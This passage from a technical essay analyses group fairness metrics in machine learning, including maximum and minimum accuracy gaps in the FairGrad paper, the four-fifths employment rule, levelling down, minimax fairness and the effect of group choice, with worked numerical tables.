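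How they chose models may also have contributed. For each method, they took the model with the lowest fairness score on validation data among those within three percentage points of the best accuracy. If that score was the mean absolute gap, as their test results suggest, a model with a higher maximum gap could still be chosen if its other gaps were small enough.

A less welcome explanation is that the majority got worse. If E's rate in the example fell to 0.47 and nobody else's changed, the overall rate would drop to 0.475. H's gap would narrow to −0.075 without any benefit to H, which is known as levelling down. The maximum gap, which belongs to G, would rise to +0.075. Per-group rates would distinguish this from a real improvement, but the paper gives only the extremes and does not say which groups they belong to.

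The rise in the maximum may also be chance. It is less than half of FairGrad's standard deviation of 0.0272, and about one standard error if the ten runs are independent. The change in the minimum is a little over two standard errors. The linear models show the same pattern: the maximum rises from 0.0297 to 0.0442 and the minimum moves from −0.1690 to −0.0679. But this is weak confirmation, because Maheshwari and Perrot used the same five random seeds in all their experiments, so the linear models probably had the same test sets as the other models.

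A higher maximum does not indicate success either. FairBatch, a competing method that samples more training examples from disadvantaged groups, raised the neural networks' maximum to 0.0470 but lowered their minimum to −0.2484.

### The best-off group as the yardstick

US employment guidelines compare each group's selection rate with that of the best-off group instead of the overall rate. Under the four-fifths rule, in title 29, section 1607.4(D) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if the rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Adverse impact means that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it.

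Any group can have the highest selection rate, which the four-fifths rule uses as its benchmark. In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 50 women. The women's rate of 0.60 is the highest, so the threshold is four-fifths of that, or 0.48, and the men's rate of 0.40 falls below it. The overall rate is 70/150, or 0.467, so the women's gap is +0.133 and the men's is −0.067.

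This yardstick is especially useful when the disadvantaged group is a majority. Suppose an employer selects 270 of 900 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another. The larger group's rate of 0.30 is 94 per cent of the overall rate of 0.32, but only 60 per cent of the smaller group's rate of 0.50. The minimum gap is only −0.02 because the larger group largely determines the overall rate. The disparity shows up in the maximum gap, which is +0.18.

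The drawback is that a very small group can set the standard for everyone. If an employer selects four of five applicants from one group, every other group needs a selection rate of at least 0.64, and changing one of those five decisions would move that threshold by 0.16.

The rule uses a ratio, so the maximum and minimum gaps are not enough to apply it. With an overall selection rate r, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is

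(r + minimum gap) / (r + maximum gap).

Maheshwari and Perrot mention the 80 per cent rule as a case where the law sets the tolerance ε, but no single ε corresponds to the rule. If every group's selection rate is within ε of the overall rate r, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is at least (r − ε)/(r + ε), which is four-fifths or more when ε is at most r/9. A tolerance of 0.05 therefore guarantees compliance when the overall rate is 0.45, but when the overall rate is 0.10, the tolerance can be no more than about 0.011. Han and colleagues present the rule as a limit on the ratio of a group's result to the average, which would be a weaker test than the regulation whenever the best-off group is well above the average.

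The rule's future is uncertain because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the guidelines. The agency had cited them in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a document about hiring tools that use artificial intelligence. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) explains that this followed a Justice Department opinion that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title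 VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act. Rescission would not repeal Title VII's own ban on unjustified disparate impact, which private plaintiffs could still enforce.

### Is a positive gap a harm in itself?

The case for treating a positive gap as a harm is clearest when groups compete for a fixed number of places. In the San José example, the employer selects 6.7 more women and 6.7 fewer men than it would at the overall rate. If there are only 70 jobs, the employer cannot remove the men's shortfall without also removing the women's surplus. Someone who considers inequality between groups wrong in itself would object to a positive gap even without competition. FairGrad's constraints fit this view, because they limit gaps above and below the overall rate equally.

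Accuracy is usually different, because a correct prediction for one person doesn't prevent a correct prediction for another. Han and colleagues associate the philosopher John Rawls with the view that the worst-performing group's performance is what matters. On this view, a better-off group's surplus is a problem only if reducing it would help the worst-off group.

Maheshwari and Perrot's proof about negative weights makes this objection precise. They show that accuracy parity requires negative weights whenever some unfair model has a lower error rate for its worst-off group than the most accurate fair model has for every group. For example, an unfair model might have error rates of 10 and 20 per cent for two groups, while the best fair model has 25 per cent for both. The unfair model has a positive maximum gap and the fair one has none, yet both groups are better off with the unfair model.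 When a group has a negative weight, training favours models that make more errors on that group. Maheshwari and Perrot acknowledge a possible link to levelling down and suggest looser fairness definitions as one way to reduce it.

A positive gap in accuracy is therefore hard to count as a harm in itself, unless equality matters enough to justify making everyone worse off. It can still be evidence of a harm, because if one group is above the overall rate, another must be below it. A positive gap in the share of scarce jobs or places is much easier to count as a harm, because the extra ones could have gone to members of other groups.

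## The most disadvantaged group's gap

The minimum gap measures the worst-off group's shortfall without averaging it with the gaps of well-served groups, as the mean absolute gap does. But the same minimum gap can occur in very different situations. Each hypothetical classifier in the table serves three groups and has a minimum gap of −0.10. The last column compares the worst-off group's number of errors with the number it would have if its accuracy matched the overall accuracy.

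| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-off group's share | Worst-off group's accuracy | Second-lowest gap | Extra errors per 1,000 people tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.080 | 5 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.005 | 5 |
| Z | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.040 | 40 |

Classifier X has a second group that is almost as badly off as its worst-off group. If a developer raised the worst-off group's accuracy to 0.95, the minimum gap would only move to −0.085, because the second group would then be the worst off. Classifier Y misclassifies 40 per cent of its worst-off group, compared with 15 per cent for X. Classifier Z has a much larger worst-off group, so the same gap means eight times as many extra errors. The minimum gap does not show any of these differences or identify the worst-off group.

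### Gap and rate

A group's gap changes by the change in its own rate minus the change in the overall rate. The gap can therefore close because the group does better or because everyone else does worse. In the next table, two groups of equal size start with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80, and four interventions change these accuracies differently.

| Outcome | First group | Second group | Overall | Minimum gap |
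|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Second group gains | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| First group loses, second gains | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Both lose | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Both gain, the first more | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.89 | −0.06 |

By the minimum gap, the outcome in which both groups lose accuracy is the best, and the one in which both gain accuracy is the worst. The two outcomes with a gap of −0.01 rank equally, although the second group's accuracy is four points higher in one of them.

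For accuracy parity, adding the minimum gap to the overall accuracy gives the worst-off group's accuracy. For Maheshwari and Perrot's unconstrained linear model on the four-group version of Adult, this gives an average of 0.8451 − 0.0420, or about 0.803.

Equal opportunity compares each group's rate of correct predictions among high earners with the overall rate among high earners, not with overall accuracy. With neural networks, FairGrad moved the minimum gap 0.0856 closer to zero, but the worst-off group's rate rose only if the overall rate fell by less than that. The accuracy figures don't show whether this happened, because gains among low earners can offset losses among high earners.

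### Evidence for and against levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticise the common practice of defining fairness as smaller gaps between groups, arguing that many fairness measures lead to levelling down. For example, if a screening model finds 90 per cent of cancers in one group and 80 per cent in another, reducing both rates to 78 per cent closes the gap. For every 1,000 cancer patients in each group, the model would then miss 120 more cancers in the first group and 20 more in the second, without benefiting anyone.

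In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in image classifiers. They applied a range of fairness methods to CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results over 13 labels. Every existing method they tested lowered accuracy for both groups. The better-off group usually lost more, so the standard fairness measures improved.

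They explain this by splitting a group's expected error into noise N (disagreement about the correct labels), bias B (the model's inability to fit the data) and variance V (additional error on new data). The expected difference between groups 1 and 2 is

|(N₁ + B₁ + V₁) − (N₂ + B₂ + V₂)|.

For a simple model on tabular data, noise and bias dominate. Both are visible in the training data, so a method that balances the groups' training errors will roughly balance their errors on new data too. A large image classifier can fit its training set almost perfectly, which leaves almost no training errors to balance and a gap of about |V₁ − V₂|, the difference between the groups' variances. The method can still narrow the gap by making the classifier worse for everyone, because a random or constant classifier satisfies equal opportunity perfectly.

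Results on medical images are more mixed. In *On Biases in a UK Biobank-based Retinal Image Classification Model*, Alloula, Mustafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect high blood pressure from retinal photographs. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the condition than to a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows averages over three runs, with the best group's AUC calculated by adding the gap to the worst group's AUC.

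| Groups | Method | Best minus worst | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment centres | No intervention | 0.104 | 0.642 | 0.746 |
| Assessment centres | Learning-Not-to-Learn | 0.089 | 0.584 | 0.673 |
| Age groups | No intervention | 0.150 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| Age groups | Domain-independent learning | 0.101 | 0.602 | 0.703 |

Learning-Not-to-Learn, which discourages the model from using information about the centre, narrowed the gap between centres while both the best and the worst centre got worse. The narrowing is smaller than the method's standard deviation over the three runs, but the worst centre's loss is about twice its standard deviation. Domain-independent learning, which gives each age group its own final classification layer, narrowed the gap by helping the worst group. A reader who saw only the gaps would count both methods as improvements. (The second method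 had a cost too: the lowest precision of any age group, meaning the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.724 to 0.702.)

Levelling down can also take a milder form in which only the better-off groups lose. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, studied groups defined by several attributes at once. They found that gains on earlier fairness measures came from degrading the best group's performance, without improving the worst group's. They propose a measure that combines the groups' absolute performance with the differences between them.

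Results differ on tabular data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute, using five datasets, including Adult. They ran each of the 256 method-task combinations 20 times. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by a statistically significant amount in 142 combinations and fell by one in 11, while the advantaged group's rate fell significantly in 130 and rose significantly in 19. Reweighting, which gives underrepresented groups more weight in training, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate from 0.605 to 0.661 and lowered the advantaged group's from 0.704 to 0.646.

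The pattern was similar for four groups defined by two attributes. Across 84 combinations of method and task, the least favoured group's true positive rate rose in 43 and fell in 4, while the most favoured group's rose in 16 and fell in 39. Chen and colleagues ranked the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data, so the least favoured group is not always the one with the lowest true positive rate.

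These results fit Zietlow and colleagues' explanation. The methods left an average training error of 9 per cent, so there were training errors to redistribute, and the changes in the training data carried over to the test data. But a higher true positive rate does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 156 of the 256 combinations, so more people received a favourable prediction that their true label did not support. Whether that helps them depends on the decision. A wrongly approved loan, for example, can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

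Levelling down is therefore a risk, but it does not always happen. It is best documented for large image models, while on tabular data a smaller gap more often comes with a real gain for the disadvantaged group. Distinguishing the two requires looking at that group's own rate.

### Why equality might still matter

The levelling-down objection comes from political philosophy. Lang explains in *Levelling down revisited* that Derek Parfit aimed it at telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. If that view is right, lowering the better-off to the level of everyone else removes something bad, even though it helps nobody. Critics find this implication absurd.

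Some egalitarians accept the implication. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) cites Gerald Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality as the best account of justice even when it requires levelling down. But Cohen and Temkin are describing justice before any compromise with other values. So they can say that the classifier with an accuracy of 0.78 for both groups is better in one respect and still reject it because it makes more errors.

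Another reply is that someone can believe a public agency owes every group equal care without believing that equality makes an outcome better. If the agency tolerates more errors for one group because improving that group's data would be expensive, the group has a complaint even if accuracy for that group is high. Levelling down would not resolve the complaint, because the agency would still not have taken more care.

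Hertweck and colleagues use the gap differently, as evidence of bias. In one of their examples, all the students deserve a B, but a teacher gives a C to everyone in one group. If the group is small, the grades vary little overall, and only a comparison of the group averages reveals the teacher's bias. This is the most convincing defence of the minimum gap. It justifies measuring the gap and investigating its cause, but not closing it by any available means.

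### Reporting the worst group's rate

The simplest protection against levelling down is to report the worst-off group's rate itself. The idea comes from maximin, the rule that the best outcome is the one in which the worst-off party fares best. Rawls's difference principle is a version of this rule that permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

Minimax group fairness applies the rule to classifiers. It selects the classifier h that solves

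min over h of (max over groups k of the error rate of h for group k).

Minimising the highest error rate is the same as maximising the lowest accuracy. By this rule, the best outcome in the earlier table of interventions is the one in which only the second group gains, with a lowest accuracy of 0.88. The lowest-ranked is the one in which both groups lose (0.78). The outcome with the widest gap ranks third out of five because its worst-off group has an accuracy of 0.83, three percentage points higher than before the intervention.

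A classifier with group accuracies of 0.80 and 0.80 has the same lowest rate as one with 0.80 and 0.95. Hertweck and colleagues describe a version of the lowest-rate criterion, by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, that also requires Pareto efficiency, meaning that no available classifier could improve one group's accuracy without lowering another's. This requirement rules out the first classifier if the second is available.

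Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, also consider only Pareto-efficient classifiers, but then choose the one closest to equality. This rule can disagree with minimax fairness. For example, if the only options give two groups accuracies of 0.95 and 0.83 or accuracies of 0.82 and 0.84, neither is better for both groups. Minimax fairness chooses the first because its lowest accuracy is higher, while Balashankar and colleagues' rule chooses the second because its accuracies are closer together.

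Zietlow and colleagues recommend the worst group's error as the main fairness measure when the harm is a high error rate. Their method for reducing it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out images and adds synthetic faces from that group to the training data. With 10,000 training images and two gender groups, the worst group's accuracy rose slightly, from 85.68 to 85.93 per cent. But the difference in true positive rates also grew, from 23.18 to 25.00 points, so the method would have counted as a failure if judged by that difference.

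With 160,000 training images and four groups, the method raised the worst group's accuracy from 61.74 to 68.06 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37 to 85.77. The minimum gap therefore narrowed from −25.63 to −17.71 points. The worst group's gain accounts for 6.32 points of this 7.92-point improvement, and the fall in overall accuracy accounts for the other 1.60.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar conflict between gaps and rates. They applied MirrorFair, the best-performing of their eight methods, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original predictions for the advantaged group. Compared with applying MirrorFair to everyone, this raised the advantaged group's true positive rate in 16 of 32 tasks and made no significant difference to the disadvantaged group's in 31. Yet the gap between the two groups' rates was significantly worse in 7 tasks and better in only 2. The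 change also produced more favourable predictions, raising the overall selection rate by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.023 when MirrorFair was applied to everyone, so an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not adopt it without other changes.

Training a model to help its worst-off group may not help that group. In the retinal study, GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group in training, reduced the lowest AUC of any age group from 0.550 to 0.472, slightly worse than guessing. The best group's AUC also fell, from 0.700 to 0.619, so the gap barely changed, from 0.150 to 0.147. The gap alone does not show that the AUC of both the best and the worst group fell by about 0.08.

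The worst group's rate also has weaknesses. If it is a true positive rate, a classifier can score perfectly by giving everyone the desirable prediction, as Zietlow and colleagues point out. The rate also depends on how hard the task is, so a worst-group accuracy of 0.80 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Without the overall rate, a reader cannot tell whether one group is doing badly or all of them are.

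Another option is to set a minimum rate for every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "levelling up" and suggest minimums for selection rate, precision or recall (the true positive rate). Lowering a group's rate never helps a classifier meet such a requirement. Choosing the minimum is difficult. It has to be based on the system's purpose because it cannot be derived from the group rates alone.

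### Badly served people in well-served groups

A group's rate is an average, so the worst-off people may belong to a group with a high average. Hertweck and colleagues raise this objection to minimax group fairness. Suppose two groups of 100 people receive a benefit that an analyst scores from 0 to 100.

| Group | Individual benefits | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 people at 80, 10 people at 10 | 73 | +6.5 |
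| 2 | 100 people at 60 | 60 | −6.5 |

Group 2 is the worst-off group, with an average benefit of 60, but the ten people with the least benefit are all in group 1. Maximising the lowest group average would mean raising group 2's average, which could be done without helping those ten people.

Hertweck and colleagues suggest judging the outcome by the average benefit of the worst-off 5 per cent of individuals, who in this example are the ten people with a benefit of 10. To detect bias against a group, they propose checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be in that 5 per cent, or whether the worst-off 5 per cent within each group have the same average benefit. Here, members of group 1 have a 10 per cent chance of being in the worst-off 5 per cent overall, and members of group 2 have none. The worst-off 5 per cent within each group have average benefits of 10 in group 1 and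 60 in group 2. Group 1, which has the positive gap, is the disadvantaged group on both tests.

The objection is weaker when the benefit is a single correct prediction. Everyone the classifier gets wrong is then equally badly off, and the group's error rate already counts them all. The objection matters more when some errors do more harm than others, or when the same person faces many predictions.

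Fairness may also concern each person's chance of a correct prediction. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi discuss a principle of the philosopher John Broome's that, in this setting, requires equal chances for actual individuals. They argue that equal group rates do not meet this requirement. Two groups could both have 80 per cent accuracy even if some members of each have a 95 per cent chance of a correct prediction and others only 50 per cent.

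### How the choice of groups decides who is visible

The analyst's choice of groups determines which shortfalls the minimum gap can reveal. In the original four-group example, grouping the predictions differently gives different results.

| Grouping | Worst-off group | Its accuracy | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D | 0.70 | −0.134 |
| A, B, C and D merged | C and D | 0.76 | −0.074 |
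| A and D merged, B, C | C | 0.78 | −0.054 |
| A, B split in two, C, D | 60 members of B | 0.60 | −0.234 |

Merging D with A gives a group of 550 people with an accuracy of 0.845. This is above the overall rate, so D's shortfall no longer appears. The last row shows a hypothetical split of B, with the classifier right about 36 of 60 people in one part and 216 of 240 in the other. The smaller part's accuracy is 0.60, which is lower than D's, even though B's accuracy as a whole is 0.84.

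A merged group's rate is the size-weighted average of its parts' rates, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Merging groups therefore never widens the minimum gap. A study with more finely divided groups will tend to report a worse minimum for the same classifier, also because small groups have less stable rates. Minimum gaps from studies with different groups are not directly comparable.

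Looking at one attribute at a time can hide a shortfall completely. The next table shows accuracies for four groups of equal size.

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| White | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Every gap by gender alone or race alone is zero. Among the combined groups, black women and white men share the minimum gap of −0.10. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which broad categories hid differences. In one, by Movva and colleagues, the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic categories than between them.

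The choice of groups can greatly change the worst group's accuracy. When Zietlow and colleagues divided the people in CelebA by gender, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the worst group was 85.68 per cent. It was 62.16 per cent when they also divided each gender by whether the person had the feature the classifier was trained to detect. The two figures come from models saved at different points in training, so the grouping does not account for the whole 23.52-point difference, but the models' overall accuracies, 89.41 and 85.65 per cent, differ by only 3.76 points.

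The groups that reveal a problem are not always the right ones for fixing it. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later research found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as clues to disease, appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. Once researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes. In their own experiments on four datasets, Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models with different groupings, and some groupings led to worse results than no intervention.

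People left out of an analysis cannot appear as the worst-off group, however the analyst groups the data. Before training their model, the researchers in the retinal study removed 1,874 images from participants who had withdrawn, participants whose ethnicity was "other", undisclosed or unknown, and an assessment centre with fewer than 0.2 per cent of the images. The published minimum for centres therefore covers only the centres that remained.

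## Working out which group is worst off from published results

A results table that lists a maximum and a minimum gap often omits the names of the groups they belong to. If there are only two groups and one is larger than the other, a reader can usually work this out from the numbers.

A raw difference of d gives the smaller group, with share p, a gap of size (1 − p)d and the larger group a gap of size pd, whichever of them is ahead. Since p is below one half, the smaller group always has the wider gap. The reading rule follows:

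- If the minimum gap is larger in size than the maximum gap, the smaller group is worst off.
- If the maximum gap is larger in size than the minimum gap, the larger group is worst off.

The rule cannot identify the worst-off group when the groups are the same size. In Maheshwari and Perrot's results on a Twitter dataset with two equally large groups, the maximum and minimum gaps have the same magnitude, so either group could be worst off. The reader also has to know which group is smaller among the people the fairness notion covers, because the smaller group for accuracy parity can be the larger one for equal opportunity.

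### Women and men in Adult

Maheshwari and Perrot do not give the number of women and men in Adult, but other papers do. The full dataset has 48,842 people. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, removed 3,620 records with missing values, which left the 45,222 people that FairGrad's authors also used. *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (2023) lists 30,527 men and 14,695 women, which add up to the same total, so women are 32.5 per cent of the people. Among high earners, their share is much lower. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) counts 9,918 men among the 11,687 high earners in the full dataset. The other 1,769 are women, or 15.1 per cent. (The share may differ slightly once the incomplete records are gone.)

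Women are therefore the smaller group under both accuracy parity and equal opportunity. For the linear model trained without any fairness method, Maheshwari and Perrot report accuracy-parity gaps of +0.077 and −0.0373. The maximum is larger in size, so it is the gap for women, and men are worst off. The equal-opportunity gaps are +0.0157 and −0.0893. Here the minimum is larger in size, so women are worst off.

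The gaps also provide a check on this reading. The size of the smaller gap divided by the sum of both sizes should equal the smaller group's share. This gives 0.0373/0.1143, or 32.6 per cent, under accuracy parity and 15.0 per cent under equal opportunity, both very close to the shares calculated from the counts.

The same model is more accurate for women but worse at recognising women with high incomes. We can roughly reconstruct how this happened from the published figures, if the same models produced the results for all three fairness notions. Under equalized odds, the raw differences for the two true labels add up to 0.181. High earners account for 0.105 of this and low earners for the remaining 0.076.

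Let h be women's accuracy among high earners and l their accuracy among low earners. High earners make up 10.9 per cent of women and 30.4 per cent of men in the full dataset. If low-earning women are ahead of low-earning men, the two accuracies are

women: 0.109h + 0.891l
men: 0.304(h + 0.105) + 0.696(l − 0.076).

Women's accuracy is 0.114 higher, and solving for the difference between l and h gives 0.48. If low-earning women were behind instead, the difference would have to be 1.02, which is impossible for two rates between zero and one. The linear model's overall accuracy on the four-group version of Adult, 0.845, then determines all the rates.

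| Reconstructed accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Low earners | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Everyone | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The model recognises low earners well but high earners poorly. Women benefit under accuracy parity mainly because 89 per cent of them are low earners, compared with 70 per cent of men.

The reconstruction also shows why the reading rule does not work for equalized odds, which has four cells even with two genders. Women are 39 per cent of the low earners, so low-earning women have a gap of about +0.047, the highest of the four. High-earning women have the lowest gap, at −0.089. Because the highest and lowest gaps both belong to women, comparing their sizes cannot distinguish women from men.

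### Detecting a reversal

An intervention can overshoot, so that the group that was behind ends up ahead. This happened on the Adult dataset with one of the baselines in the FairGrad paper, Reduction, which turns fair training into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. The table shows the equal-opportunity results for linear models.

| Method | Maximum gap | Minimum gap | Worst-off group | Raw difference |
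|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | +0.0157 | −0.0893 | Women | Men lead by 0.105 |
| Reduction | +0.116 | −0.0204 | Men | Women lead by 0.136 |
| FairGrad | +0.0177 | −0.0037 | Men, on average | Women lead by 0.020, on average |

Reduction shrank the minimum gap from −0.0893 to −0.0204, even though the raw difference between women and men grew by 30 per cent and changed direction. The minimum is smaller only because it is now the men's gap, and men make up 85 per cent of the high earners, so their rate can hardly be far from the overall rate. Women's lead would have to reach 0.0893/0.15, or about 0.60, for the minimum gap to be as large as it was when women trailed by 0.105.

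The maximum gap shows the problem clearly because it rose to more than seven times its earlier value. The mean absolute gap also rose, from 0.0263 for the unconstrained model to an implied 0.034 for Reduction. The Reduction mean is the sum of the absolute gaps, 0.1364, divided by four cells, two of which have gaps fixed at zero.

FairGrad's two gaps imply that women make up 0.0037/0.0214, or 17 per cent, of the high earners, but their actual share is 15 per cent. The two figures differ probably because women were not ahead in every run. The published gaps are averages over five runs, and in a run where men lead, the maximum gap is the men's and the minimum is the women's.

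Let W be women's lead averaged over all five runs, counting it as zero in any run where they do not lead, and let M be the same average for men. Then

average maximum = (1 − p)W + pM
average minimum = −pW − (1 − p)M.

The absolute values of the two averages add up to W + M, so W + M is 0.0214. The signed averages add up to (1 − 2p)(W − M), which is 0.0140. With p = 0.15, W − M is 0.0200, so W is about 0.021 and M about 0.001. These values could arise, for example, if men led by about a third of a percentage point in one run and women led by an average of 2.6 points in the other four.

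The estimate for men is fragile, because it would be zero if women's share of the high earners were 17.3 per cent. But the unconstrained and Reduction rows both imply 15.0 per cent, and they probably come from the same five test sets. The conclusion about women is much firmer. On average, they went from ten percentage points behind to two points ahead with FairGrad.

When results are averaged over runs, the reading rule identifies the group that trails on average, which may not trail in every run. If the trailing group changes between runs, the share implied by the same equations moves from p towards one half. A reader who knows the true share can check for this by comparing it with the implied share.

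### When the mean and the minimum disagree

A reversal can also make the mean absolute gap and the minimum gap lead to opposite conclusions. This happened with Reduction on both Adult and CelebA under accuracy parity. The maximum gaps in the three rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from the mean and the minimum, which is possible because with two groups the absolute values of the maximum and minimum gaps add up to twice the mean absolute gap.

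| Dataset | Model | Mean absolute | Maximum | Minimum | Worst-off group | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Unconstrained | 0.0571 | +0.077 | −0.0373 | Men | 0.114 |
| Adult | Reduction | 0.0361 | +0.0235* | −0.0487 | Women | 0.072 |
| CelebA | Unconstrained | 0.0204 | +0.0170* | −0.0238 | Men | 0.041 |
| CelebA | Reduction | 0.0242 | +0.0283* | −0.0201 | Women | 0.048 |

On Adult, the raw difference and the mean both fell by more than a third, but the minimum widened because the trailing group changed from men, the larger group, to women, the smaller one. Men originally trailed by 0.114, which made their gap 0.325 × 0.114, or 0.037. Women then trailed by 0.072, which made their gap 0.675 × 0.072, or 0.049. Reduction would have had to bring women to less than 0.055 behind men to improve on the original minimum.

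The opposite happened on CelebA, where men are the smaller group. The unconstrained gaps imply that men's share is 0.0170/0.0408, or about 42 per cent. Men trailed by 0.041 at first and led by 0.048 afterwards. Although the difference between the two groups grew, the minimum gap narrowed because the worse-off group was now women, the larger group. Men's lead could have grown to about 0.057 before the minimum gap became as wide as it was at the start.

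In general, suppose the larger group trails by d and an intervention leaves the smaller group trailing by a new difference d′. The minimum gap widens whenever

(1 − p)d′ > pd, or d′/d > p/(1 − p).

For women in Adult, the limit is 0.48, so if women became the worst-off group, the minimum gap would be slightly wider even if the raw difference halved. If the shortfall instead moves from the smaller group to the larger, the limit is (1 − p)/p, which is 1.4 on CelebA under accuracy parity and 5.7 on Adult under equal opportunity.

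For two groups, the mean absolute gap under accuracy parity is always half the raw difference in their accuracy, so it is the better guide to how unequal they are. A change in the minimum gap is easy to interpret only if the same group is worst off in both models. Otherwise, it compares different groups' shortfalls, such as women's in one model and men's in the other.

### Rows with missing minus signs

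The reading rule works only if the published extremes have the right signs, so a reader cannot apply it directly to the "Constant" and "Constrained" rows in the FairGrad paper, where the minimum gaps are positive.

For the constant predictor on Adult, the counts of women and men are enough to recover the missing sign. A classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right for about 89.1 per cent of women, 69.6 per cent of men and 76.1 per cent of all people in the full dataset. The accuracy-parity gap should be about +0.130 for women and −0.065 for men. Maheshwari and Perrot list 0.138 and 0.067. These sizes are close to those from the counts and imply that women make up 33 per cent of the group (0.067/0.205), so the lower entry should almost certainly be −0.067.

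The "Constrained" rows are harder to correct because the minus sign could have disappeared in two ways. The authors may have calculated the largest and smallest signed gaps correctly and then lost the minus sign, or they may have dropped the signs first and tabulated the largest and smallest absolute gaps. Suppose the smaller group trails and the true gaps are +0.02 and −0.08.

| What went wrong | Maximum column | Minimum column |
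|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Minus sign lost after taking the extremes | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Absolute values taken first | 0.08 | 0.02 |

If the minus sign was dropped after the maximum and minimum were computed, the minimum column has the larger number, and restoring the sign gives the correct result. If absolute values were taken first, the larger number is always in the maximum column. Adding a minus sign to the minimum column would then give +0.08 and −0.02, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the smaller group was ahead.

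Absolute values are the more likely explanation, since the positive minimums occur throughout the rows for these two baselines and nowhere else. Perrot's later paper with Andrey and Erraji also calculates the extremes from absolute gaps. If the values are absolute, a "Constrained" row still shows how far apart the two groups are, because the sizes of their gaps add up to the raw difference, but it does not show which group is worse off.

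A similar check works on rows with the correct signs. For two groups, the absolute values of the maximum and minimum gaps should add up to twice the mean absolute gap, or four times under FairGrad's version of equal opportunity. If they don't, one of the three numbers is wrong or the paper uses a different definition.

### When the smaller group is ahead

The reading rule does not assume that the smaller group is worse off. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption can do real damage. They tested six fairness interventions on student records from a public college in Ontario, which wants to predict which students will complete their programmes so that advisers can contact those who may not. They adjusted the predictions without access to the underlying model, as a college would have to if it bought the system from a vendor.

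International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often than for domestic students. Two of the interventions, as the researchers implemented them, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, which gave international students a further advantage. The table shows how often each model predicted success, first among students who did succeed and then among students who did not.

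| Method | Successful, domestic | Successful, international | Unsuccessful, domestic | Unsuccessful, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.921 | 0.981 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| Reject Option | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.384 | 0.582 |
| Bias Mitigation | 0.921 | 0.990 | 0.438 | 0.773 |
| Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.164 | 0.087 |

Reject Option changes predictions close to the decision threshold in favour of the group it treats as disadvantaged. Under equal opportunity, it widened domestic students' shortfall from 6 to 10 percentage points. When McConvey and colleagues chose the disadvantaged group by its observed results, the method favoured domestic students, and the gap in how often the model predicted success was smaller than before the intervention.

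In the last two columns, international students are worse off than domestic students among those who struggle. The calibrated model missed 56 per cent of struggling international students and 44 per cent of struggling domestic ones. Bias Mitigation raised the figure for international students to 77 per cent. These missed students do not appear on any adviser's list, because the model predicts they will succeed. Among students who do succeed, domestic students are worse off. The reconstructed rates for Adult follow a similar pattern, with women behind among high earners and ahead among low earners.

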